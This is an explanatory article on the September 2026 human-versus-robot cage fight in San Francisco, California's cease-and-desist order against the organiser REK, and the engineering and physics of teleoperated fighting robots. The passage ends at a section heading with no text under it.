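# California's order against the "Human vs Robot" cage fight

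## The fight, the state's order and the organisers' reply

On Friday 18 September 2026 the influencer Frankie LaPenna fought three humanoid robots, one after another, inside a cage in San Francisco. A local company, Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK), staged the event, called "Human vs. Robot". Five days later the California State Athletic Commission ordered REK to stop holding fights of this kind without the commission's approval. REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, replied that the law covers only fights between "two persons", and that a robot is not a person. According to IBTimes Australia's *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights*, neither side has tested its argument in court.

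The commission, part of the California Department of Consumer Affairs, licenses and supervises boxing, kickboxing and mixed martial arts (MMA), in which fighters may both strike and wrestle. It enforces the Boxing Act, also called the State Athletic Commission Act, which begins at section 18600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The commission sent REK a cease-and-desist letter, which is an agency's written order to stop an activity it considers unlawful. Such a letter is not a court judgment, but in it the commission warned REK of a misdemeanor, a crime less serious than a felony.

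REK usually stages fights between two robots. A pilot outside the cage controls how each robot moves and strikes, while software on the robot keeps it upright. The company held its first San Francisco gala at the Kezar Pavilion in February 2026 and its second in August, and has also held events in Tokyo and Vancouver, according to the French article *Le combat en cage « humain vs robot » était illégal, déclare la Californie*. Private events start at $10,000, as Tom's Hardware's *Robotics startup has real human vs. robot cage match* reports, and players who do well enough in REK's simulator can qualify to pilot a real robot in front of an audience. Liv has named *Real Steel*, a 2011 film about boxing robots, as an inspiration, according to Infobae's *California detiene los combates no autorizados entre peleadores humanos y robots humanoides* (2026).

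LaPenna, a 29-year-old from Michigan, makes stunt videos. In the best known of them, he pretends to sit through a dull Zoom meeting while doing something absurd. He has 3 million followers on Instagram and more than 9.6 million subscribers on YouTube, according to Greenbaum (2026) in *The Machines Have Won (Their First MMA Fight Against A Human)*. He has no professional MMA experience, according to MyMMANews' *Human vs. Robot MMA fight*. Liv told the Los Angeles Times that it was LaPenna who pushed for the fight. Liv said REK thought its robots "ready to fight amateur fighters like Frankie, but not actual MMA fighters yet". LaPenna signed a waiver of liability before entering the cage.

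### The three bouts

The Los Angeles Times has the fullest account of the night. LaPenna, who is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 205 pounds, wore spiked gloves, a helmet and protective padding. Greenbaum says the padding would have got him disqualified from a real MMA match. About 100 people watched from around the octagon, the eight-sided cage that MMA promoters use.

LaPenna's first opponent was small, and people at the fight called it "the child robot". He dominated it, and it "didn't put up much of a fight", according to TechSpot's *Humanoid robots pummel YouTuber in cage matches* (2026).

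The second robot, which appears in most of the photographs, is a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes, made up to look like the machine in the *Terminator* films. REK listed it at 6 feet and 200 pounds, half a foot taller than LaPenna and about as heavy. T3's *When UFC and Robot Wars collide* identifies it as a T800, a model from the Chinese manufacturer EngineAI that shares its name with the films' killer robot. Several early reports had instead credited REK with building it.

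LaPenna opened with punches that knocked the robot back. Then the pilot began making it kick. According to TechSpot, one kick to the face drove LaPenna into the side of the cage, and another to the stomach put him on his back. A further kick landed so hard that the robot fell and its head came off. LaPenna seemed to gain strength as the bout went on, and he finished it standing with one foot on the crumpled machine. At an earlier robot tournament, which EngineAI held in Shenzhen in July, another T800, called Matador, took a high kick that knocked its head out of place, fell, and tore the head off while trying to get up, according to Freedom Bunker's *Influencer Fights “Terminator” Robot In Wild Cage Match* (2026).

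For the third bout REK sent in a robot styled after the alien hunter of the *Predator* films. LaPenna again started well, landing punches and kicks and taking the machine to the ground several times, but it got up each time, and he tired. TechSpot also mentions a robot that floored him with a fast series of punches to the face, presumably this one, since it was neither the child robot nor the Terminator. LaPenna eventually asked to stop. "He doesn't get tired. He doesn't stay down," he said of the robot afterwards. "I thought he'd be dead."

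LaPenna hurt his hand punching a metal frame, an injury that IBTimes Australia put in its headline. Liv said LaPenna had hurt the hand "a bit" and was otherwise unharmed. None of the reports describes a fracture or a hospital visit, so Liv may well be right, though he staged the fight and could be expected to play down the injury. Videos of the bouts have together drawn more than 10 million views on YouTube.

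### Who won, and whether it was the first

Coverage in the first week gave the impression that the robot had won. On 20 September REK posted a short clip of the Terminator bout and promised more footage. The clip ends with LaPenna on the canvas after a jumping kick and the robot shaking out its limbs. TMZ's *Influencer Frankie LaPenna Gets Butt Kicked By Terminator-like Robot In Boxing Match* (2026) ran the next morning. NDTV Sports' *World’s First Human vs Robot MMA Fight Goes Viral* (2026) followed a day later. It reported that the robot had beaten LaPenna, citing REK's own Instagram account, and misdated the fight to the Monday. Greenbaum was still calling it a win for the machines on 28 September.

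REK said afterwards that LaPenna had kept fighting and defeated the robot. Gulf News' *First human vs robot cage fight goes viral, but who actually won?* reported both that statement and reports that someone had stopped the fight at the knockdown, but left the question open because REK had not yet released the complete footage. The Los Angeles Times describes all three bouts in full and says LaPenna won two. Its account is the most reliable, and it also explains the early one, since the knockdown did happen but came before the end. A later report, Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did California Send a Cease and Desist*, says LaPenna took "the first two rounds" and won, which agrees with the Los Angeles Times if "rounds" means bouts.

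"Won" is a loose word here, because there was no official result, scorecard or accredited referee, according to Mediafax's *Terminator vs. influencer. Cum s-a încheiat primul duel om-robot*. Some writers doubt that it was a fight at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Government Officials Order the Robot Cage Fights to Stop, Organizers Say*, compares it to professional wrestling and thinks LaPenna exaggerated the effect of the blows, as wrestlers do. REK denies that anyone fixed the result. According to its description of the video, LaPenna and "Nick, the robot operator" both had instructions to try their best. Liv has said that REK "didn't actually want to hurt him", which is a little hard to reconcile with a pilot trying his best. But Wilkins offers no evidence of a script beyond how the fight looked, and a performer can exaggerate the effect of a kick that really did knock him over.

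REK billed the event as the "first human vs. robot fight in history", but its post of 20 September made the narrower claim that it was the first fight between a human and a "Terminator robot". Gulf News and T3 both note that nobody has independently verified the claim. The closest rival in the coverage is a clip, mentioned by Freedom Bunker, in which a T800 kicks EngineAI's own chief executive across a room, but that was for a product video and hardly counts as a fight.

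There is also some indirect support for REK. In November 2025, Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Ready To Be First State To Have Human Vs. Robot Combat* still treated such contests as something to prepare for. Pedersen, who wanted Wyoming to deal with the safety questions early, recalled the influencer and boxer Logan Paul predicting that such a fight would happen within five years, and it happened in less than one. REK may well have held the first such fight before a paying or invited crowd, but nobody can rule out an earlier, unnoticed one in a laboratory or a garage.

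### The commission's letter

The commission sent its letter on 23 September, though several outlets, including TechSpot, give the date as 30 September, the day Liv posted a photograph of the letter on X. The commission addressed it to REK, to Liv, and to "all persons holding, promoting, advertising or sponsoring" unsanctioned cage fights between humans and humanoid robots. The recipients could therefore include venues and sponsors that the letter doesn't name.

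Tom's Hardware reproduces the central passage, in which the commission gave two orders:

- Unless the commission has approved it first, REK and the others must not stage or publicise a boxing or MMA contest, match or exhibition "involving any human" in California.
- They must stop promoting or taking part in such an event without a licence, for which the commission cites section 18640 of the Business and Professions Code.

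The commission then warned that, under sections 18870 and 18878 of the same code, it is a misdemeanor to hold or attempt to hold a contest, match or exhibition without a required licence, or to aid and abet someone else who does. The crime it describes is the unlicensed event itself, whether or not a letter was sent, so IBTimes Australia is slightly inaccurate in saying that ignoring the letter is a misdemeanor.

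Tom's Hardware infers from the words "involving any human" that the commission would have left REK alone had only robots fought on 18 September. REK's earlier San Francisco shows, at which robots fought robots, fit that reading. Under this wording, the commission's authority depends on LaPenna's presence in the cage, regardless of his opponent. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the Boxing Act lets the commission claim authority on that basis. The commission also claims authority over an "exhibition", so REK would gain little from calling the night a show.

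In the quoted orders, the commission does not ban fights between people and robots as such. It objects that REK never applied for approval. Wilkins doubts that this distinction makes much practical difference, since a commission that must approve every event can refuse each human-robot fight without announcing a general ban. That is a fair point about the commission's power, although a promoter who applied and was refused would at least have a decision to contest.

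The commission said little to the press. In a statement emailed to the Los Angeles Times, a spokesperson for the Department of Consumer Affairs said the commission is "committed to protecting the safety of the public and integrity of combat ...". The spokesperson added that unsanctioned activity puts the "physical and financial well-being" of those involved at risk and that the commission will not tolerate it. Freedom Bunker attributes the same words to a spokesperson named Monica Vargas.

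The commission also said that it would consider new guidance as robot technology develops, according to a second Infobae report, which draws on a New York Times article. Attack of the Fanboy reports that officials told the Daily Mail much the same. Neither report gives a timetable or indicates what the guidance would contain. The remark suggests that the commission thinks its present rules do not fully address these fights, even though it insists that they already apply.

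### "We made it boys"

Liv's first public response was the caption on that photograph of 30 September: "We made it boys." The next day, LaPenna wrote on X that he had fought a robot and that "within 12 days the state of California passes a new law" against such fights. In a second post he congratulated Liv for having "disrupted the system".

California had passed no new law. Only the legislature can amend the Boxing Act, and the commission only applied existing sections of the code to a new kind of event. The 12 days run from the fight to Liv's photograph, but the letter came five days after the fight. The post was probably a joke, but a new ban would imply that the fight had been legal when REK held it, which the commission disputes.

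Liv gave more considered answers in interviews. According to Attack of the Fanboy, he called the letter silly in the New York Times. He wrote to the Los Angeles Times that REK had not sought approval because a boxing match needs "two persons", and that the commission was welcome to "argue in court that actuators are somehow persons". (Actuators are the motors that move a robot's joints.) He added that a court case "would give us nonstop media coverage, even if we incurred a fine."

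There is no reason to think this is a bluff. According to Infobae, the LaPenna fight produced the most-watched material REK has posted. The company had expected fights between robots to be its main attraction, and Liv described the public's appetite for seeing people fight machines as insane. For a young company with a game to sell, a letter from the state is inexpensive publicity, and a trial might cost even less per viewer. However, a misdemeanor can bring penalties other than a fine, and Liv mentions only a fine in the email.

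He has since acted more cautiously than he has written. "We are avoiding it for now," he told the Los Angeles Times about fights between people and robots. He still maintained that the commission "has no legal case", but thought it "may not be worth the battle", and he talked of moving to Las Vegas or to "a state that is less lame". His statements about the future are not quite consistent. The Los Angeles Times understood from him that REK eventually plans more of these fights, while Infobae, following the New York Times, reported no plans to repeat the format.

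REK has so far kept people out of the cage, and at its next San Francisco event, on 20 November, robots fought only other robots. A Taiwanese report published five days later, 商傳媒's *人形機器人格鬥賽掀熱潮 持刀對決引發加州監管關注* (2026), attributes the change to the commission's letter and mentions no further step by the commission.

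## How a person controls a fighting robot

Nick, the pilot who steered the robots against LaPenna, used teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance and watches what it does to correct it. Infobae points out that the Terminator name suggests far more independence than the machine had.

Robots that punch under human control are older than REK. In 2015, MIT News described HERMES, a two-legged disaster-response robot that punched through drywall while Joao Ramos, a doctoral student, controlled it from a few feet away in an exoskeleton of wires and motors. When the robot's fist hit the wall, Ramos felt a jolt at the waist and leaned back by reflex, and the robot rocked back too. Ramos therefore controlled both the punch and the robot's balance, whereas a REK pilot controls only the punch and a balance controller keeps the robot upright.

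### The machines in the cage

LaPenna's first opponent, "the child robot", was a Unitree G1, and the two larger robots were adapted versions of EngineAI's T800, according to TVovermind's *Viral Video Looks Like Sci-Fi*, which relies on the Daily Mail. If that is correct, the Predator was also a T800, in a different costume.

The G1, from the Hangzhou company Unitree, stands about 1.3 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and has 23 or 29 motorised joints, depending on the version. Mike Kalil's *Is EngineAI China's Next Humanoid Robotics Giant?* says REK began in 2025 with underground fights between G1s, which pilots controlled through virtual reality (VR).

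The T800 is much bigger, though perhaps not as big as REK claimed. REK listed its Terminator at 6 feet and 200 pounds. EngineAI lists the T800 at 173 centimetres (5 feet 8 inches) and 75 to 85 kilograms (165 to 187 pounds). By EngineAI's figures, the robot was two inches taller than LaPenna, rather than the six inches REK's listing implied, and weighed less than he did. Mike Kalil says that production models like REK's are reportedly closer to 6 feet, but he converts this to 1.5 metres, which is under 5 feet, so I would not rely on his figure.

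The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'* (2025) also gives the T800's height as 173 centimetres, and includes a report that the prototype was a little taller. REK's skull-like head and other costume parts presumably added some height, so the maker's figures are probably more reliable for the robot without its costume.

Most reports say the T800 has 29 joints, as does the headline description on EngineAI's page. But the page's specification table lists 25 for the Basic and Open Source editions, 29 for the Pro and 32 for the Max, not counting joints in the hands. Even the Pro's 29 is doubtful, because the table also gives it three joints in the neck, one in the waist, six in each leg and seven in each arm, which makes 30. Nobody has reported which edition REK bought.

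The price is even less certain, and EngineAI's page doesn't list one. Mikeshouts reported a Chinese pre-order price of 180,000 yuan, or about $26,000. Mike Kalil gives a starting price of around $40,000 and reports that Liv values REK's T800s at $100,000 each. Liv says they are the only ones in the United States, and that REK imported them before the Federal Communications Commission banned unauthorised foreign-made robots of this kind. Scarcity may explain much of the difference, though an owner also has reason to value his robots highly.

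All four editions have a maximum joint torque, or turning force, of 450 newton-metres, enough to hold up about 46 kilograms at the end of a horizontal bar one metre long. EngineAI doesn't say which joints reach it, but they are probably the hips and knees. Elsewhere, EngineAI gives the joints' instantaneous peak power as 14,000 watts.

### What Nick was holding

The Los Angeles Times' *'Human vs. Robot' cage match was a hit* (2026) says only that a human operator controlled the robots remotely. IBTimes Australia says the pilot used a remote VR system, and TVovermind quotes a writer for the news site inkl who says the same. Other reports say that REK's pilots use either a VR headset or a gamepad, but don't say which one Nick used. EngineAI supplies the T800 with a handheld touchscreen remote.

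VR is the best-supported explanation, but it can't account for everything the robot did. An ordinary headset with two hand controllers tracks the head and hands but not the legs, and the most damaging blows of the night were kicks. Unless Nick wore extra sensors, he probably started the kicks with a button or stick, and the robot then performed a move that engineers had prepared. EngineAI's page shows several such moves, including a flying kick, a roundhouse kick and a "five-hit kick".

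REK's equipment has also changed. Futurism (2025) described pilots with headsets and arm-worn "combat controllers". At REK's August 2026 gala, the winner, Hiroyuki Osone, wore a helmet styled after the *Gundam* robot cartoons while piloting a T800, according to Mike Kalil.

### From the pilot's hand to the robot's fist

REK has published little about its software, so this section describes the usual design for humanoid robots. The numbers come from *RoboStriker*, a paper by Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), who taught Unitree G1 robots to box.

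When the pilot throws a straight right in VR, the hand controller reports its position many times a second. The software rescales the movement because the pilot's arm and the robot's arm differ in length (the T800's is 60 centimetres). It then calculates the shoulder and elbow angles that would put the robot's fist in the matching place. With a gamepad, a button press calls up a stored punch, which is already a sequence of poses for the robot's body.

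The robot can't simply adopt those angles, because throwing an arm forward pushes the rest of the body back, and the outstretched arm then shifts the robot's weight towards its toes. The balance controller corrects for both. In Yin and colleagues' design, the controller is a neural network that runs 50 times a second. It uses the state of the robot's body, the next three poses to copy and its own previous output to produce a target angle for each of the 29 joints, including those in the legs, so a punch with the right hand also moves the hips and ankles.

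A stored punch already contains those three future poses, but a live pilot hasn't made them yet. If the poses are consecutive, they cover 60 milliseconds, so a teleoperation system built this way would have to wait that long or predict the poses.

Each motor then has to turn its joint towards the target. The standard rule is proportional-derivative control:

torque = Kp × (target angle − angle) − Kd × (angular velocity)

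The first part works like a spring with stiffness Kp. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor turns it. The second part works like a shock absorber, opposing movement in proportion to the joint's speed, and Kd sets how strongly. Without it, the arm would swing past the target and back again.

In an invented example, Kp is 100 and Kd is 5. When the elbow is 0.8 radians (46 degrees) short of its target and opening at 4 radians per second, the torque is 100 × 0.8 − 5 × 4 = 60 newton-metres, so the arm speeds up. When the elbow is 0.1 radians short and opening at 6 radians per second, the torque is 100 × 0.1 − 5 × 6 = −20 newton-metres, so the motor slows the arm.

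Yin and colleagues set the two constants, Kp and Kd, from each joint's inertia, which is its resistance to being sped up or slowed down. Kp is the inertia times ω², and Kd is twice the inertia times ζ times ω. The natural frequency, ω, is 10, and the damping ratio, ζ, is 2. A damping ratio above 1 means that an undisturbed joint settles on its target without overshooting. The network can still make a punch faster by setting the target beyond the point the fist has to reach.

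The rule doesn't include what the fist hits. If LaPenna's helmet stops the punch with the elbow 0.3 radians short of its target, the velocity drops to zero and the motor keeps pushing with 30 newton-metres until new targets arrive. The impact also pushes the robot backwards. The balance controller updates 50 times a second, so it can begin to respond within about 20 milliseconds by bending a knee or taking a step. Mike Kalil reports that EngineAI has also tried soles from the company PaXini on the T800, which measure the force under the foot up to 150 times a second.

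Sometimes the correction fails, as it did when the Terminator kicked LaPenna and fell over. The robot then relies mostly on software to get up, because a pilot at ringside can't act out the movement with two hand controllers. EngineAI's *Competition Rules* (2026) for its T800 fighting league award points for getting up as a separate skill. A robot earns 15 points if it gets from the floor to a fighting stance within three seconds, 10 if it takes up to ten seconds and 5 if it takes up to twenty. Teams must show this from both face-down and face-up positions. In the league's knockout matches, a fallen robot has 30 seconds to stand, three times as long as a boxer gets.

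### Training the balance controller

Engineers train the balance controller's network by reinforcement learning instead of writing its corrections by hand. In this trial-and-error method, a program scores each attempt and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An untrained network would make a real robot fall constantly, which would soon wreck it, so the early attempts take place in a physics simulator.

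Yin and colleagues first recorded professional boxers in motion-capture suits. They mirrored the recordings left to right, which doubled them to about 30 minutes of punches, defence and footwork, and then fitted the movements to the G1's proportions. In the simulator, the network gained points for matching the boxers' poses and speeds, and lost them for jerky movement, overextended joints and unwanted contact. Each attempt lasted at most ten seconds and ended early if the robot's posture collapsed. The team ran 4,096 simulated robots at once on one graphics card. At real-time speed, that many robots would gather more than an hour of practice every second.

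A network can do well in a simulator by relying on details that are wrong in the real world, such as one exact value for the floor's grip. The team therefore varied the contact materials, the joint errors and the torso's centre of mass during training, and occasionally shoved the robots. A network that works under all these variations is more likely to work on a real robot, which will differ a little from any simulation. The team also measured the physical robots and adjusted the simulator to match.

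EngineAI's league also starts in simulation. Judges run each team's control software in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and teams that qualify then install it on a real T800 robot.

This kind of training doesn't prepare a robot for everything. In July 2025 Liv posted a video of a REK humanoid, DeREK, thrashing as it hung from a crane, until the crane came down. According to Futurism, Liv said this happened because the robot's feet weren't touching the ground, so its usual means of keeping stable didn't work. That is plausible, because a controller trained only on a floor may keep making corrections that have no effect in the air. The same problem could occur in a cage if a fighter tackles a robot and lifts its feet off the mat.

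Pilots train in simulation too. In UploadVR's *REK Wants To Let VR Headset Wearers Pilot Real Fighting Robots*, Liv said that the virtual robots in REK's game would have the same movement mechanics as the real ones. On the game's Steam page, REK says that the robots use "active self-balancing AI" instead of canned animations, so a player who swings too hard can tip the robot over. Players must reach the game's "Pro" level before they can pilot a real robot, according to Tom's Hardware, which says the simulator is available on Steam and Meta Quest headsets. The Steam page, however, lists it as "coming soon" and invites players to request access to a test version.

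Osone's win in August suggests simulator practice carries over to a real fight. His robot reportedly fell during the bout, and he got it back up with a recovery sequence he had rehearsed in the simulator.

### What a delay does to a punch

A pilot always acts on old information, because light from the cage has to reach a camera or the pilot's eyes, the pilot has to move, and the command has to pass through the software and the motors before the robot's fist arrives. The total delay of 150 milliseconds used here is an illustration, not a measurement of REK's system. It is optimistic, since people commonly need about 200 milliseconds just to react to something they see.

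During a delay of 150 milliseconds, an opponent's head swaying at 1 metre per second moves 15 centimetres, roughly its own width, so a punch aimed at the middle of the face would miss or graze. A quick dodge at 2 metres per second moves the head 30 centimetres. If the pilot's reaction adds another 200 milliseconds, even the slower movement carries the head 35 centimetres.

Errors in the robot's own movement are small by comparison. In Yin and colleagues' simulations, the tracked points on the robot's body were on average 3.9 centimetres from where they should have been. A faster balance controller wouldn't help much, because at 50 updates a second the wait for the next update is at most 20 milliseconds, or 2 centimetres of head movement at the slower speed.

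A pilot has to predict where the opponent will be or choose blows that don't need much precision. A wide kick at the body of a tired man with the cage behind him is much more likely to land than a jab at a moving head. This may partly explain why kicks did most of the damage to LaPenna.

### What the pilot decides and what the software decides

The pilot chooses when to attack, which blow to throw, roughly where to aim it and whether to advance or back away. The software sets the angle of every joint, the position of the feet and the torque of each motor. Reflex Arc, a company that works with REK, reportedly provides the software for balance and the prepared moves.

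How the pilot and the software divide control depends on the device. In VR, the pilot's hand traces the path of the punch, while with a gamepad the pilot picks a punch and the software supplies the path. In either case, the balance controller can alter the movement, such as by shortening the robot's reach to keep it from toppling, so the pilot doesn't fully control how hard or exactly where a blow lands. But the software described here never starts an attack. Nick decided to throw every kick that hit LaPenna, which is one reason to ask whether the pilot legally counts as an opponent.

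### Robots that box without a pilot

Researchers have also begun to replace the pilot with software. Training it by having two simulated robots fight and rewarding the winner works badly. Most combinations of a robot's 29 joint angles make it fall, so it rarely stays up long enough to learn a useful punch.

Yin and colleagues avoided this by separating the two jobs, much as REK does. They compressed the boxers' movements into a code of 32 numbers. One network outputs a code, which amounts to choosing a move, and another turns it into joint targets that keep the robot upright. The robots first practised against an opponent that stood still, then fought each other. In those fights, each learned from a mixture of its newest tactics and an average of its older ones. The averaging matters because a robot that trains only against its opponent's latest style tends to lose the ability to beat earlier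 ones.

The separation made a large difference in simulation. The full system won every bout against robots that had learned by controlling their joints directly. It won 92.5% of bouts against similar robots that were also rewarded for human-like movement, and 68.5% against a rival that used the same 32-number code but a simpler form of practice. Each figure comes from 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts.

These are strong results for the method but weaker evidence of fighting ability. A robot lost when any part of its body other than its feet touched the ground, so a bout was partly a test of balance. A punch counted as landed if its force exceeded 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, and 68.5% of the system's attempts did so. The opponents were all other versions of the researchers' own software, with no human pilots among them.

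The team also ran the system on two real G1s, which boxed without the flailing that direct joint control tends to produce. The paper gives no win rates for the real robots. They relied on cameras in the room, which tracked markers on each robot's pelvis 100 times a second. The system combined those positions with readings from the robots' joints to work out where the fists and torsos were. LaPenna has no joint sensors, so to fight him the system would need another way to track his hands and body, preferably through the robot's own cameras.

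Simulations can hide the difficulty of tracking an opponent. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), two simulated G1 robots with 23 joints each box in an arena 10 metres square, and blows to the head or torso reduce the opponent's hit points, as in a video game. The simulator gives each robot the exact position and speed of its opponent's gloves. A robot in a real cage would have to estimate both from camera images, with some error and delay.

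That obstacle may not last long. The Los Angeles Times has also reported on AI robots that beat elite table tennis players. These robots must track a ball much smaller and faster than a boxer's glove, though they don't have to withstand punches. EngineAI's league already allows autonomous control as well as remote control and teleoperation, so a team could enter a T800 with no pilot. The league has scheduled its semi-finals and final for December 2026 and January 2027.

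## How much harm a robot's blow can do

The only published measure of the robots' strength comes from the fight video, which lists the Terminator's kick force as 850 pounds (about 3,780 newtons), according to the Los Angeles Times. TVovermind, citing the Daily Mail, says REK gives the same figure for its larger robots in general and compares it with roughly 650 pounds for an average adult. The Korea Daily's *Humanoid Robot Combat* (2026) gives 385 kilograms, which is the same figure converted.

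REK hasn't explained how it got the number. A sensor on a bare wall gives a higher reading than one behind a thick pad, because the pad spreads the blow over a longer time. REK also hasn't said which kick the figure describes, or whether it is the best of many attempts or an average. REK sells robot fights, so it has a reason to prefer the highest reading.

The figure is at least physically plausible. The T800's strongest joints produce 450 newton-metres, so a hip motor at full torque, pushing through a leg 0.9 metres long, would press the foot forward with only 500 newtons. The rest of the force would have to come from the moving leg stopping suddenly on impact. A 4-kilogram mass moving at 6 metres per second and stopping within 10 milliseconds would produce a peak force of about 3,800 newtons. Both the mass and the speed are plausible for a metal leg.

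### What the force does to a 93-kilogram man

Peak force is the highest force during a blow, and contact time is how long the blow lasts. Impulse combines them: it is the force added up over the whole contact, and it determines how much speed the target gains. In a simple model the force rises and falls smoothly, like half of a sine wave, which gives:

impulse = (2/π) × peak force × contact time

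change in speed = impulse ÷ mass of the target

LaPenna weighs 205 pounds (93 kilograms). The table shows how a blow peaking at 3,780 newtons would affect him for two assumed contact times. The last column shows how far back he would have to step to stay upright, assuming a standing person moves like an upside-down pendulum with its centre of mass 0.95 metres up.

| Contact time | Impulse | Speed gained | Step needed |
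|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 24 newton-seconds | 0.26 m/s | 8 cm |
| 50 milliseconds | 120 newton-seconds | 1.3 m/s | 40 cm |

The same "850 pounds" can therefore describe a blow that barely moves the man it hits or one that makes him take a long step backwards. To deliver the second, longer-lasting blow, an 80-kilogram robot would need much more than a fast leg. It would have to put its whole body behind the kick and lose 1.5 metres per second of speed in the collision. A jumping kick can do that, and one knocked LaPenna to the canvas in REK's first clip.

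Even then, the kick alone wouldn't throw him across a cage. A man sliding backwards at 1.3 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, stops after about 17 centimetres. The Israeli news site ynet, which had seen only the 44-second clip, found it suspicious that the last kick sent him back several metres and suggested that the scene might be staged. LaPenna's own legs must have carried him most of that distance, which gives the suspicion some support. But people who lose their balance stagger backwards, often for several steps, so the distance doesn't show that he was acting.

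Bruises and fractures depend less on impulse than on the peak force, the size of the contact area and the part of the body hit. In experiments on cadavers with small flat impactors, noses broke at a few hundred newtons, cheekbones at very roughly 1,000 to 2,000 and foreheads at around 4,000 or more. A bare metal foot striking with 3,780 newtons could therefore break most of the bones in a face, even if the blow lasted 10 milliseconds and hardly moved the rest of the body. The same blow to the thigh or stomach might leave only a deep bruise, though a kick to the abdomen can also injure organs.

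A blow can injure the brain without breaking any bone. If the head moved freely as a 5-kilogram mass, a force of 3,780 newtons would accelerate it at 756 metres per second squared, or 77 times gravity. Researchers who reconstructed concussions in professional American football found an average of about 100 times gravity, with wide variation, so 77 is high enough to be a concern. The Terminator kicked LaPenna in the face. His helmet would have lengthened the contact and lowered the peak acceleration, but nobody has published by how much.

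He also wore motorcycle gear, which REK insisted on. According to TVovermind, Liv told the Daily Mail that LaPenna first wanted no protection, then asked for more after seeing what the robot could do. LaPenna compared the blows to being hit with a baseball bat, "but even worse", because the robot's limbs are denser and heavier. That may be how it felt through the padding. But a full swing of a bat is much faster than a T800's kick and lands on a narrower area, so it would probably do more damage.

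### How that compares with a human fighter

Trained boxers hit about as hard as REK says its robot kicks. *Biomechanics of the Head for Olympic Boxer Punches to the Face* (Walilko, Viano and Bir, 2005) reports that seven Olympic boxers punched a dummy's instrumented head with an average force of 3,427 newtons, about 10% less than REK's figure. Their fists moved at about 9 metres per second with an effective mass of 2.9 kilograms, giving an impulse of roughly 26 newton-seconds, close to that of the 10-millisecond kick.

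*Development of a Boxing Dynamometer and Its Punch Force Discrimination Efficacy* (Smith, Dyson and colleagues, 2000) reports punch forces measured with a wall-mounted device. Elite boxers averaged 4,800 newtons with the rear hand, intermediate boxers 3,722 and novices 2,381, so REK's robot kicks about as hard as an intermediate boxer punches. *The Damaging Punch* (Atha, Yeadon and colleagues, 1985) reports that when the heavyweight Frank Bruno hit a padded pendulum, the force peaked at 4,096 newtons within 14 milliseconds of contact. For a padded target, 10 to 50 milliseconds is therefore a reasonable estimate of contact time.

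Kicks are harder to compare. Published figures for trained martial artists range from under 2,000 newtons to about 9,000, largely because researchers use different targets and sensors. REK's 850 pounds falls well inside that range, as does its 650 pounds for an average adult, which is also unsourced.

The claimed force is therefore roughly what an amateur would face from a competent boxer of his own size, which is a good reason not to let an untrained man face the robot without a helmet. The robot is also easier to hit than such a boxer and probably easier to avoid. The Korea Daily notes that the machines moved too slowly to dodge LaPenna's attacks well.

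Liv judged the robots ready for amateurs but not for professionals, probably meaning that they lacked skill and a professional would beat them too easily. As a safety rule, this would be the wrong way round, because professionals know how to slip a kick and how to fall, and amateurs are more likely to take its full force.

### Limits for robots that work near people

Factory robots work under much stricter limits. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits for robots that share a workspace with people, as ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 it added them to its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot traps a person or only bumps into them. For a brief bump, the limit is 280 newtons on the chest and 220 on the abdomen. The standard allows no brief contact with the face.

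REK's figure is more than 13 times the chest limit and 17 times the abdomen limit. However, ISO based its limits on the point where contact starts to hurt, because a worker may be bumped many times in a career and never agreed to be hit. An Olympic boxer's punch would exceed the limits by nearly as much. The comparison is more useful for judging the danger to a referee, technician or spectator within the robot's reach.

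Those limits also depend on the robot staying in place when it stops. An arm bolted to the floor can cut its power and lock its brakes, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must keep balancing to stand. It is meant for workplaces, so even a finished version wouldn't determine how a robot may fight a person.

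Basic safety questions about fights with robots were still open in November 2026. They included how strong the barriers must be, how much force to allow and how to cut the power in an emergency, according to VietNamNet's *Robot hình người tung cước, đấu lưỡi dao trên võ đài* (2026), which relays Interesting Engineering's report on REK's robot-only event that month. At that event, robots crashed into the transparent barrier around the ring and left small pieces of debris on the floor.

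### Dangers a human opponent doesn't pose

The only injury reported on 18 September came from LaPenna's own punch. A fist and a face both give a little on impact, which lengthens the contact, but a steel frame hardly gives at all. If a punch with an impulse of 26 newton-seconds stops in 10 milliseconds, the peak force is about 4,100 newtons. If it stops in 5, the peak doubles to about 8,200. The hand takes the same force as the frame. IBTimes Australia contrasts the injury with Liv's promise of a blood sport "without anyone getting hurt". That is a little unfair to him, because he was describing fights between robots, as Infobae's *El video de boxeo entre el influencer Frankie LaPenna y un robot* (2026) makes clear.

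A falling robot may be more dangerous than a kicking one. REK lists the Terminator's weight as about 90 kilograms, so it releases about 800 joules if its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres as it topples. The four-kilogram leg moving at 6 metres per second carries only 72 joules. The floor would normally absorb much of the impact, and a pilot may recover the robot's balance in time, but a man lying under it could be hit by a metal shoulder or head with most of the machine's weight behind it. This could easily have happened in the second bout, when the Terminator fell after landing a kick.

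A tired boxer also hits less hard and gives his opponent time to recover, whereas a robot's kick stays about as strong until its battery runs down or its motors overheat. By the end of the third bout, LaPenna was exhausted and least able to protect himself.

Damage doesn't reliably stop a robot either. After a kick dislodged its head in Shenzhen, the T800 Matador went on punching at its opponent and kicking the air, according to Slashdot's *Robot 'Decapitated' in World's First-Ever Humanoid UFC Fight*, which quotes Newsweek. A human fighter hurt that badly would be unconscious, and the referee would already have stepped in. With a robot, somebody has to notice the fault and decide to switch it off.

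Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people enjoy these videos because they fear robots, are frustrated with them, and want to see a human kick one. He also warned that a robot programmed to throw punches would be difficult and terrifying to escape, according to the Korea Daily's account of a New York Times report. LaPenna's opponents were slow, and their pilot could ease off at any time. Goldberg's warning applies more to a faster machine with no pilot, particularly inside a locked cage.

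### Injuries and near misses so far

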